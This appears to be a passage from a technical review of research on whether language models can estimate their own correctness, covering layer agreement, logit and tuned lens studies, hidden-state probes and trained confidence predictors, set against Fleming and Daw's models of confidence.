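The noisy read-out would count as second-order in Fleming and Daw's framework, because the two variables are no longer identical. But for the question of whether a language model can catch its own mistakes, it belongs with the first-order accounts, because the later signal contains no new information.

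The lower limit of 0.5 on first-order confidence assumes two options and a choice that always follows the evidence. A language model often samples its answer, so if it gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, it will sometimes produce one of the least likely. A purely first-order signal would then correctly assign that answer a confidence of 0.1. Even with greedy decoding, the most likely of many options may have a probability well below 0.5. Tests of error detection in language models are therefore informative only if the later signal indicates an error in an answer that the model's own probabilities favoured.

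The effect of a choice on confidence is harder to isolate in a language model than in a person. Once a language model has written its answer, the answer becomes part of the text it reads. Any rating of an answer must also depend on which answer it is, so a change in the rating is not enough to show the effect. A researcher could insert an answer that the language model did not choose and test whether what it treats as true shifts towards that answer. But such a shift might only reflect a tendency to go along with whatever the text contains. To support the second-order model, the shift should be larger when the later computation has less access to the original evidence, as in Fleming and Daw's simulations.

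Correlation is the part of the model most relevant to layer agreement. With the earlier settings, but with a confidence variable that agrees with the choice (*X*<sub>conf</sub> = +1 and the action is +1), the probability that the true state is +1 is 0.88 without knowledge of the action. Knowing the action raises this to 0.98 if the two variables are independent given the true state, and to 0.93 if their correlation is 0.5, but leaves it at 0.88 if their correlation is 0.9. Neighbouring layers of a transformer share most of the contents of the residual stream, since each layer only adds to what it receives. If their errors are as closely correlated as that implies, agreement among ten layers may provide little more evidence than one layer alone.

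## Observing agreement between layers

Layers share most of their contents, but disagreement between them could still be a warning sign if they disagree more often when the answer is wrong. Xie and colleagues introduced layer agreement as a confidence score in 2024 and tested it mainly on models that write out their reasoning before answering.

They first tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on logic puzzles from PrOntoQA. This dataset uses invented categories so that memorised facts do not help. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, they trained a probe on every layer to predict whether the statement in the puzzle was true. The probes became more accurate as the model wrote more of its reasoning. But over the last two steps, accuracy in the middle and later layers diverged, which suggested that the later layers did not fully use information that the middle layers contained.

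### Counting the layers that agree

Probes do not reveal which answer a layer favours, so Xie and colleagues used the logit lens for the score itself. They decode a latent prediction from each intermediate layer at the answer token and count how many match the final answer:

$$\text{layer agreement} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\}$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the latent prediction of layer ℓ, and *ŷ*<sup>L</sup> is the final answer. The term in the sum is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

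To correct for the logit lens's bias toward particular answers, Xie and colleagues take each layer's median probability of "True" relative to "False" across all questions in the dataset. A layer's prediction counts as "True" only if its probability is at or above that layer's median. Suppose a layer gives "True" a probability between 0.91 and 0.99 on every question, with a median of 0.95. A question at 0.97 then counts as "True" and one at 0.93 as "False". The correction needs no answer key, but it does need a batch of similar questions, about half of them true. Xie and colleagues balanced their datasets to meet this condition. Applying the correction to a single question would require first running the model on many others.

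Xie and colleagues illustrate the score with a puzzle given to Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The puzzle lists 17 general statements, including "Jompuses are tumpuses" and "Impuses are amenable". Given that Polly is a jompus, the model must decide whether Polly is amenable. In one sampled chain of reasoning, it goes from jompus to tumpus to yumpus, finds that no yumpus is amenable, and correctly answers "False". In another, it states that jompuses are impuses, which is not in the puzzle, and wrongly answers "True". The correct chain scores 0.875 and the wrong one 0.656, which correspond to 28 and 21 of 32 layers, although the formula as printed would divide by 31. Xie and colleagues chose the chains with the highest and lowest agreement for this puzzle, so the gap is larger than a typical one.

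A score of 0.656 is also weaker support for an answer than it appears, because in a true-or-false task a layer with no information about the answer still matches it about half the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that the first *n* layers match by chance and all the later ones agree with the final answer. The expected number of matches is then 32 − *n*/2. A count of 28 gives *n* = 8 and a count of 21 gives *n* = 22, so under this assumption the correct answer was settled about a quarter of the way through the network and the wrong one about two-thirds of the way through. The estimate is rough, because with 22 layers matching by chance, the count would typically vary by two or three.

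### How much the score helps

The main experiments covered four models (Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8×7B) and four datasets of true-or-false questions. BoolQ has questions about a short passage, CoinFlip has questions about which way up a coin is after a series of flips, and PrOntoQA and ProofWriter require three-step deductions.

Chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer usually had lower agreement than those that ended in a right one. Showing the model a few worked examples raised agreement. Asking it to write out its reasoning lowered agreement but made the answers more accurate. Agreement scores are therefore only informative for comparing answers produced in the same way.

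To see whether the difference was large enough to be useful, Xie and colleagues sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took a vote over their answers, weighting each chain by its layer agreement. If three chains answer "True" with agreement of 0.6 each and two answer "False" with 0.95 each, "False" wins by 1.9 to 1.8. The table gives the average accuracy over the four datasets, in percent, when the models reason step by step.

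| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, greedy decoding | 60.6 | 67.9 | 71.2 | 76.8 |
| 40 chains, equal votes | 61.8 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
| 40 chains, using the final layer's margin | 62.2 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| 40 chains, weighted by layer agreement | 62.4 | 70.6 | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| 40 chains, agreement with learned layer weights | 63.8 | 71.2 | 76.8 | 81.1 |

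Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points, which match the differences between the first row and the fourth. But for three of the four models, most of that gain comes from sampling 40 chains. The plain agreement score adds only 0.6 points over equal votes for Llama-2-7B and at most 1.7 for any model.

The third row is the more important comparison for a theory of confidence. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at the final layer, so it requires no access to earlier layers. Layer agreement beats it by 0.2 to 1.2 points in the table. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks the problem into simpler questions, layer agreement did slightly worse than the margin for three models and 0.7 points better for the fourth, for an average gain of zero. Most of the information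 that layer agreement adds to the vote was already available from the final output.

Fitting one weight per layer, using 500 held-out questions from each dataset, helps more than counting every layer equally, and it raises Llama-2-7B from 62.4 to 63.8. Weights fitted only on PrOntoQA worked about as well on the other datasets, so the useful layers seem to be similar across tasks. However, a score with fitted weights is closer to a small trained probe that takes latent predictions as its input than to a simple measure of agreement, and its success shows that some layers are more informative than others.

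The score also did not help a model that could not do the task. Llama-2-7B scored 49.0% on PrOntoQA, no better than guessing, both with equal votes and with votes weighted by agreement. One would expect this if most of its right answers were lucky guesses, since nothing inside the model would distinguish them from unlucky ones.

### A proposed cause

To find out why reasoning makes layers disagree, Xie and colleagues examined the two components of each layer separately. They measured the attention from the answer token to the original statements, the question and the written reasoning. In the middle layers, this attention concentrated on the question and the reasoning.

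Xie and colleagues then looked for the MLP components that push the model towards its final answer. They trained a probe on the last layer to predict whether the model would say "True" or "False", and searched every layer for the vectors closest in direction to the probe. The closest 0.1% clustered in the late layers. They conclude that the layers that process the reasoning and the layers that determine the output are poorly aligned, so the model may reach a correct prediction midway and then fail to output it.

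The evidence for this is only correlational, because the study did not change the middle layers to see whether the final answer improved. The search also favours late layers because its target direction comes from the last layer. Earlier layers may represent the same answer in a different format, which is the problem the tuned lens was built to address. The mismatch is a plausible explanation, but the measurements would look much the same if the middle layers also promoted the answer in a form that the probe could not detect.

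### Similar paths for right and wrong answers

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They used the tuned lens to study five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 11 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they traced the probability of the model's final answer letter across the layers, then averaged these paths separately for right and wrong answers.

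In both averages, the probability of the chosen letter stayed low for many layers and then rose abruptly at about the same depth. It levelled off lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but that difference persists to the final layer, where anyone who can see the output probabilities can measure it without a lens.

Kim and colleagues calculated prediction depth, the layer at which the eventual answer becomes the top prediction and stays there. If uncertain answers take longer to settle, wrong answers should have greater prediction depth, and they usually did, but mostly by a small amount. Kim and colleagues report that 97% of the correlations between error and prediction depth were positive and that 80% were below 0.3. The individual values they list give somewhat different shares, with 81 of 85 (95%) positive and 58 of 85 (68%) below 0.3. If half the answers are wrong and prediction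 depth follows a bell curve in each group, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, and a correlation of 0.2 to about 0.61.

The gap in average prediction depth between right and wrong answers tended to be wider on datasets where the model was more accurate. This trend was statistically significant in two of the five models and narrowly missed significance in a third. Kim and colleagues take it as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt their processing to uncertainty. The two largest models showed no significant trend, which counts against that interpretation. Lucky guesses are a simpler explanation. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random among four options. If it scores 40% on a dataset, it knows only 20% of the answers and guesses another 20% correctly, so half of its right answers are lucky guesses. On an easier dataset where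 it scores 85%, only about 6% of its right answers are. The same internal difference between knowing and guessing would look much smaller on the harder dataset, because so many of the right answers there are guesses.

### Reconciling the two results

The two papers' numbers are fairly compatible, although the papers sound contradictory. A signal that only weakly separates right from wrong answers should improve a vote by about a point. Both papers found little signal on BoolQ, the only dataset they share. Kim and colleagues found their lowest average correlations there (between −0.08 and 0.23 when the model could see the passage), and Xie and colleagues found less disagreement between layers there than on the logic and coin tasks.

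The remaining gap could come from the task. Kim and colleagues' models answer with a single letter, so the comparison is between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the vote compares several such passages for the same question. A faulty passage can conflict with the original statements. In the Polly example, the reasoning implies "True" while the puzzle implies "False", and the model reads both as it produces its answer. Low agreement may partly reflect this conflict, which cannot arise without written reasoning.

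The choice of lens also affects the measured disagreement. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it could miss disagreement when a middle layer favours another answer. The logit lens with median balancing can overstate disagreement instead. It labels about half the questions "True" at each layer even if the layer contains nothing relevant, and the resulting noise counts as disagreement.

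Prediction depth depends only on the last time the top answer changes between layers. If the model's final answer ranks first from layer 10 onwards except at layer 25, its prediction depth is 26, but its layer agreement falls by only one layer. Both measures ignore how much probability a layer gives its top answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) instead defines each layer's confidence as the probability it gives to the final answer, so a layer at 0.51 counts less than one at 0.99.

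Applying both lenses and both measures to the same answers, with and without written reasoning, would show which of these differences matters. Conflict in the written reasoning is the only candidate that would make layer agreement useful for a reason other than general uncertainty.

### What the middle layers add to the last ones

Layer agreement is worth computing only if earlier layers provide information that the final layer lacks. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) explain that two answers may have the same final probabilities even though one formed gradually over the second half of the network and the other changed drastically in the last few layers. They expected the gradually formed answer to be more trustworthy.

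They tested this on three Llama 3 models that write commands for external software tools. For each command, they decoded a preliminary version from every layer and measured how similar each was to the final command. They then trained a classifier that used these similarities and the final command's probability to predict whether the command was correct. The training set had 1,500 examples covering 50 tools.

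The classifier was no better calibrated than simple methods that rescale the final probability without using the other layers. But it led to better decisions about which commands to run when mistakes were penalized. The best version beat the rescaled probabilities on all three models when the penalty for a wrong command equaled the reward for a right one, and on two of the three when the penalty was nine times the reward.

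Even so, the final probability was the most important input, two to three times as important as any single layer's similarity score. The logistic regression, the simpler of the two classifiers, did about as well with the final probability alone as with all the inputs. Similarities from the second half of the network were more useful than those from the first half, where the decoded text looked random.

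When Subramani and colleagues tested the classifier on tools that were missing from its training data, its advantage over the rescaled probabilities disappeared. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from recognising the type of command. Work on image questions by Fedzechkina and colleagues makes this more plausible. They asked models whether an object was in a picture, and found that they could recover more about background objects from the scores for "Yes" and "No" across all the layers than from the two final scores. Some of the extra information in earlier layers therefore concerns the question rather than the quality of the answer, and a classifier could use it to learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong.

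Other studies that use a lens find the clearest signal near the end of the network. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, measured how closely each layer's vector aligns with the output vector of the token that layer favours. On school mathematics problems, this alignment separated a small Llama model's right answers from its wrong ones in the last three layers, most clearly in the last. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which examines models that label news as real or fake, reports that the middle layers often favour an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. A count that included those layers would partly measure when the model switches to the required answer format.

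Classifiers trained directly on activations predict correctness best at earlier layers. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) finds that they do best between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, with a peak at layer 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. This need not conflict with the lens results, because a lens detects only information that already appears as a preference for some token, while a trained classifier can detect information in any form. The middle layers may contain more information about correctness than their latent predictions show, in which case counting those predictions is a poor way to extract it.

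### Late layers that change confidence but not the answer

The last layers sometimes adjust confidence after the answer is settled. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 32 layers, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy began to rise at around layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. Calibration error kept growing until around layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers. Three other models showed a similar pattern. They call this late drop in calibration error a confidence correction phase. It is clearest on tests of knowledge, because accuracy on reasoning tasks keeps rising, which makes the correction hard to separate from the gain in accuracy.

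Layer agreement does not capture this correction, because a layer that favours the final answer counts as one match whether its confidence is excessive or appropriate.

The timing resembles post-decisional processing in people, where further processing after a choice changes confidence. But calibration can improve without new evidence about individual answers. Lowering every confidence by the same amount can reduce calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. Joshi and colleagues report calibration error but not AUROC, which measures that separation, so the late layers may be lowering confidence across all answers.

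Averaging the changes that the last three layers make to the residual stream, then adding the resulting vector during a run, improved calibration without reducing accuracy. A vector from one set of subjects worked on others, but the vector from Phi-2 did not work on Mistral or Llama-2. The result shows that something other than the choice of answer can shift confidence, though a general reduction in confidence would also explain the result.

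Averaging across layers raises the same issue. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their answers from 0 to 9 and applied a lens at the point where the model gives its rating. They averaged the scores of the last several layers and took the mean of the resulting distribution. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, this reduced calibration error from 0.188 with the last layer alone to 0.017. When they took the most probable rating instead of the mean, averaging the layers made almost no difference (0.283 against 0.279). Averaging therefore seems to help by changing how the probability spreads over the ratings. Extending the average back to the middle layers added very little.

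### When settling late is a good sign

Experiments on newer reasoning models complicate the idea that early agreement means a better answer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They examined every token the model wrote, not only the answer. They call a token "deep-thinking" if the lens's distribution first comes close to the final one in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later.

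Responses with a higher share of these late-settling tokens were more often correct. That share's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with 0.53 for log-probability confidence, and was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and test. At first sight, this reverses Xie and colleagues' result.

The correlations are less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups by their share of late-settling tokens and correlated the groups' average accuracies. If the five groups were 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52% accurate, the correlation could be 1 even though the best and worst groups differed by only four percentage points. Kim and colleagues correlated individual answers, so their much smaller correlations are not comparable with these.

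Both directions can also be right, because they concern different tokens. Chen and colleagues show an example in which common words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while the results of calculations settle late. A response with a high share of late-settling tokens may just contain more calculation and less filler. In the same example, the answer "13" settles late when the model first writes it and progressively earlier as the model repeats it. Good reasoning has often already produced the answer before the model states it as final. Early agreement at that final token would then mean that the preceding text makes the answer obvious, and late settling during the reasoning would show where the model computed it.

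Layer agreement is a limited indicator of correctness. A model that makes an error early and repeats the result several times could have high agreement at the final answer, because the text now points clearly to the wrong number.

### Which model of confidence fits

Layer agreement compares successive stages of one computation. Every latent prediction comes from the same residual stream that produces the answer, so the score does not provide independent evidence about the question. In terms of the confidence models, it is closest to a first-order signal. This fits its small advantage over the final layer's margin, because under a first-order account, a second measurement of the same decision should add little.

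Prediction depth can also be compared to decision time. Monkeys' confidence depends partly on how long they take to decide, and an answer that becomes the top prediction late in the network resembles a slow decision. The weak but consistent link between error and prediction depth supports the comparison. The abrupt rise at similar layers for right and wrong answers counts against it, because slow decisions should be markedly more common when the evidence is poor. A transformer also runs all its layers for every token, however easy, so reaching an answer early has no advantage.

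A more basic difference is that the monkeys acted on their own confidence by choosing the sure reward, while in the layer-agreement experiments a researcher counts the matching layers and a separate program weights the votes. None of these studies shows that a model has access to its own layer agreement. Such access is possible in principle because attention at each layer reads the states that earlier tokens had at the same depth. At the position after the answer, the model could therefore compare the answer's states from middle and late layers. Testing whether models do this requires intervening on those states.

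Disagreement between layers is not evidence of a separate evaluator either. If a middle layer favours "False" but the final answer is "True", the earlier result could be an unfinished calculation, a format the lens decodes incorrectly, or information that later layers didn't use. Xie and colleagues' probe results are tentative evidence for the last explanation. Such information could support a second-order judgement if its errors were partly independent of the output's errors. But some part of the model would still have to compare the information with the output and use any difference as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

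A convincing test would start with answers the model itself favoured, and match right and wrong ones on final probability, prediction depth and type of question. If an internal signal still ranked the right answers above the wrong ones, it would contain information that neither a first-order signal nor decision time provides. The researcher would then remove that signal. If the answers stayed the same but the model's later ratings or corrections no longer distinguished right from wrong, the removal would have impaired the model's evaluation of its decisions without changing the decisions themselves. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex had this effect on the rats that waited for water. Joshi and colleagues' vector changes confidence and leaves accuracy intact, but they did not test whether it affects the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

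## Training probes to read confidence from hidden states

Probes can detect information about correctness that latent predictions miss. Since 2022, researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, in some cases before it generates any text.

### Early work on knowledge and truth

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. A small output unit added to the model produces the estimate at the last token of the question, before the model answers.

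After training on trivia alone, the largest model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On other tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.928 for arithmetic to 0.606 for LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a story passage. It was 0.624 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding other tasks to the training, but not GSM8K, raised the GSM8K AUROC to 0.752. Calibration transferred less well than ranking, and on LAMBADA the model trained on trivia gave low estimates for almost every passage.

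The estimates also depended on the rest of the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Training had used only questions without added context, so the model can't have learned merely which trivia topics are hard. Correct hints for a mathematics problem raised the estimate more than incorrect ones did, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

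Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model together with the new output unit, so this training may have created some of the signal they measured. A linear probe on a frozen model mostly picks out information the model already computes.

In the same year, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth inside a frozen model without using any correct answers. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup>, and training minimises this quantity:

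$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term rules out the trivial solution of giving both a probability of 0.5.

Truth is not the only property that satisfies these conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once researchers remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", but another feature may be more prominent. For example, exactly one of the two versions contains the answer the model would give. A probe that found this property would seem to detect truth wherever the model is usually right, but would fail on the model's confident mistakes.

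In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell used labelled examples to train a classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Later work has questioned whether classifiers like theirs detect truth at all.

### Probes compared with simpler signals

A probe is worth training only if it beats signals that need no training, such as the model's output probabilities or stated confidence. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *LLM Microscope*, using six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100, either with its own answer in view or with only the question. They also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether the answer was correct. Some used the hidden state at the first token of the answer. Others used logit lens measurements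 from every layer, such as the entropy of the decoded distribution and the rank of the token the model went on to write.

In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) built a more elaborate probe. For each layer, they fitted two Bayesian linear regressions that predict how the layer will change its input, one using only questions the model had answered correctly and the other using only questions it had got wrong. They scored a new answer at each layer by which regression better predicted the observed change, and a final regression combined the most useful scores.

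The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models in each study.

| Study and test | Asking the model | Output probability or sampling | Trained on internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, trivia | 0.51–0.78 | not listed separately | 0.75–0.85 (logit lens), 0.62–0.77 (hidden states) |
| Liu and colleagues, MMLU | 0.49–0.63 | not listed separately | 0.71–0.94 (logit lens), 0.58–0.74 (hidden states) |
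| Dakhmouche and colleagues, MMLU | not tested | 0.65–0.81 (probability of the chosen option) | 0.77–0.83 |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues, trivia | 0.74–0.83 (P(True)) | 0.79–0.84 (semantic entropy) | 0.87–0.90 |

Semantic entropy measures agreement among sampled answers by grouping them by meaning and calculating how widely they spread across the groups. The trivia probe in the last row read the model's activations while the model judged its own answer, so the probe could use any self-evaluation that P(True) triggers.

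Asking a model how confident it is works badly on average, but it isn't always worse than using a classifier that reads the model's internal states. When Llama 3 8B could see its answer, it scored 0.783 on trivia, almost level with the logit-lens classifier (0.790) and far ahead of the hidden-state classifier (0.647). Gemma 2 9B came equally close when it saw only the question.

Dakhmouche and colleagues tested their method on four models using MMLU. As a first-order account predicts, hidden states added almost nothing to the output probabilities for two of them. The method improved on the probability of the chosen option by 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Ministral 8B, compared with 0.027 for SmolLM3 and 0.18 for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3's output probabilities ranked its answers poorly, so the probe had more to add. Its last layers may distort a cleaner signal from earlier in the network, which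 would still be a first-order explanation. Giving the raw hidden states to the same final regression came within 0.001 of the full method on every model, so the Bayesian regressions contributed almost nothing.

The most important inputs to Liu, Jain and colleagues' classifiers came from the final layer. Classifiers that used all the earlier layers outperformed those restricted to the final one, but they also had many more inputs from which to recognise the type of question. Both studies trained and tested on questions from the same benchmark, where recognising the type of question helps a classifier make better predictions.

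### Transfer to new kinds of question

Testing a probe on a different kind of question removes much of this advantage. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran such a test with about the simplest probe possible. They took the hidden state at the last token of each trivia question, averaged it separately over the questions that the model later answered correctly and those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

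$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages, and the score measures how far a new question's state *h* lies towards the "correct" side. About 160 questions were enough to find a useful direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

As a control, the researchers trained another predictor on OpenAI embeddings of the question text alone. This predictor can learn which topics are difficult for a model but has no access to the model's internals. They trained both the probe and the text-only predictor only on trivia. The table shows AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

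| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

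On new trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. An AUROC of around 0.8 on familiar questions is therefore no evidence of self-knowledge, since a predictor without access to the model's hidden states can achieve it. The probe did better than the text-only predictor on new subjects, where the latter lost most of its accuracy. On GSM8K, neither did much better than chance.

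### What else a probe may have learned

Transfer rules out some shortcuts, but not all of them. For one Mistral model, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction that represents how familiar a name is would transfer from trivia to cities and birth years but fail on word problems, whose difficulty has little to do with names. Familiarity is a real and useful fact about the model, but it concerns the question and would be the same whatever answer the model gave.

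*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that come from ignorance from errors that come from a strong but misleading association. For example, a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" is guessing, while one that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association between him and the city, though he was born in Honolulu. The researchers blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the output changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others.

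| Signal (Llama-3-8B) | AUROC, other errors | AUROC, association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Output probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views predict the easier errors nearly as well as the probe does, without using any information from inside the model. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and that this recall looks much the same when the answer is false. Their sorting method contributes to this result, because it selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But these errors also resembled correct answers in ways that the sorting did not guarantee, such as the size of the subject's vector in early layers.

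The same overlap made it hard to teach the model when to refuse. After training on association-driven errors, Llama refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. After training on the other errors, it refused 82% of questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

The 0.69 is the most interesting figure for a theory of confidence. Output probability was useless on these errors, so the hidden state held some information about correctness that output probability lacked. That information could be a rudimentary second-order signal. It could also reflect the type of fact, if the model's associations are more often misleading about, say, birthplaces than official languages.

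Controls for such shortcuts vary in strength. Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier on the words and lengths of the question and answer to predict whether a model would approve its answer, change it, or get it right at the second attempt. The classifier scored only 0.56 to 0.59, so a simple verbal shortcut is unlikely. But counts of individual words capture much less about a question's difficulty than the embeddings that did so well on trivia, so subtler cues could remain.

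Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is, by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data. If it did, both models should give the same estimate for each question. On 650 questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average estimate was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, the averages were 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness rather than another model's.

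A model may also fail to use information about correctness that is present in its hidden states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option that the model chose. The probe for the right option was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers. Unless that probe learned part of the task from its labels, the model evidently had information that could have improved its answers but did not use it. A confidence signal in the hidden states could likewise have no effect on the answers.

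### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Nicolas Yax, Stefano Palminteri and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer investigated what confidence training teaches models. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, published in September 2026, they trained ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a generated set of arithmetic problems. Training and test questions came from different categories. In medicine, the test categories were ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

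The models answer with a single letter, so the researchers could calculate both accuracy and output consistency directly from the probabilities of the *M* options:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = p(\text{correct option}), \qquad \mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

*H* is the entropy of the distribution. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one.

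Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01. The entropy is 0.168 and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88. If the 0.97 had been on the right option, the accuracy would have been 0.97 and the consistency still 0.88. A network that learned to report consistency would give the same confidence in both cases.

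The researchers added adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and a linear probe after the last layer. They trained these to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. The adapted network could no longer answer questions, so the network that estimates confidence is a modified copy of the one that answers.

Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their chance of being right, and these estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (*r* = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but confidence was now read from a probe instead of the model's written answer. An untrained probe would have given arbitrary values, so it could not serve as a baseline. Because the method changed, some of the improvement may come from reading the network differently rather than from teaching it anything. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had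 found that probes on unmodified models usually did much better than stated confidence. Training a probe without the adapters would show how much the adapters add.

### Accuracy near the training data and consistency further away

On medical test questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence forms a U shape when plotted against accuracy. It is high for questions the model reliably gets right, lower for those in between, and high again for many it reliably gets wrong. The same estimates rise almost linearly with output consistency, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

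The U shape follows from the formulas. A model with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.01 can have a consistency of 0.88, while an even spread over four options gives an accuracy of 0.25 and a consistency of zero. Any estimate that tracks consistency will therefore be lowest when accuracy is near chance and rise as accuracy moves away from chance in either direction.

The estimates also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's true accuracy was often lower because it kept choosing the same wrong option. An estimate below 25% would rate the model's chosen answer as less likely to be correct than a random guess. That would be the four-option equivalent of error detection in Fleming and Daw's sense, which a first-order system cannot achieve.

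On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). For each of the ten models, Yax and colleagues subtracted the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy. The difference averaged −0.12 on the academic and medical questions and +0.27 on arithmetic.

They suspected the cause was the distance between training and test questions. The arithmetic test category, easy multiplication, is close to several training categories, including easy addition and medium multiplication, whereas philosophy is not much like law or chemistry. They tested every trained model on all five versions of the datasets, which included four-option and ten-option forms of MMLU-Pro and arithmetic. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic (+0.23) but consistency on academic and medical questions (−0.14). Models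 trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency everywhere (−0.13), including on arithmetic, so arithmetic questions alone did not explain accuracy tracking.

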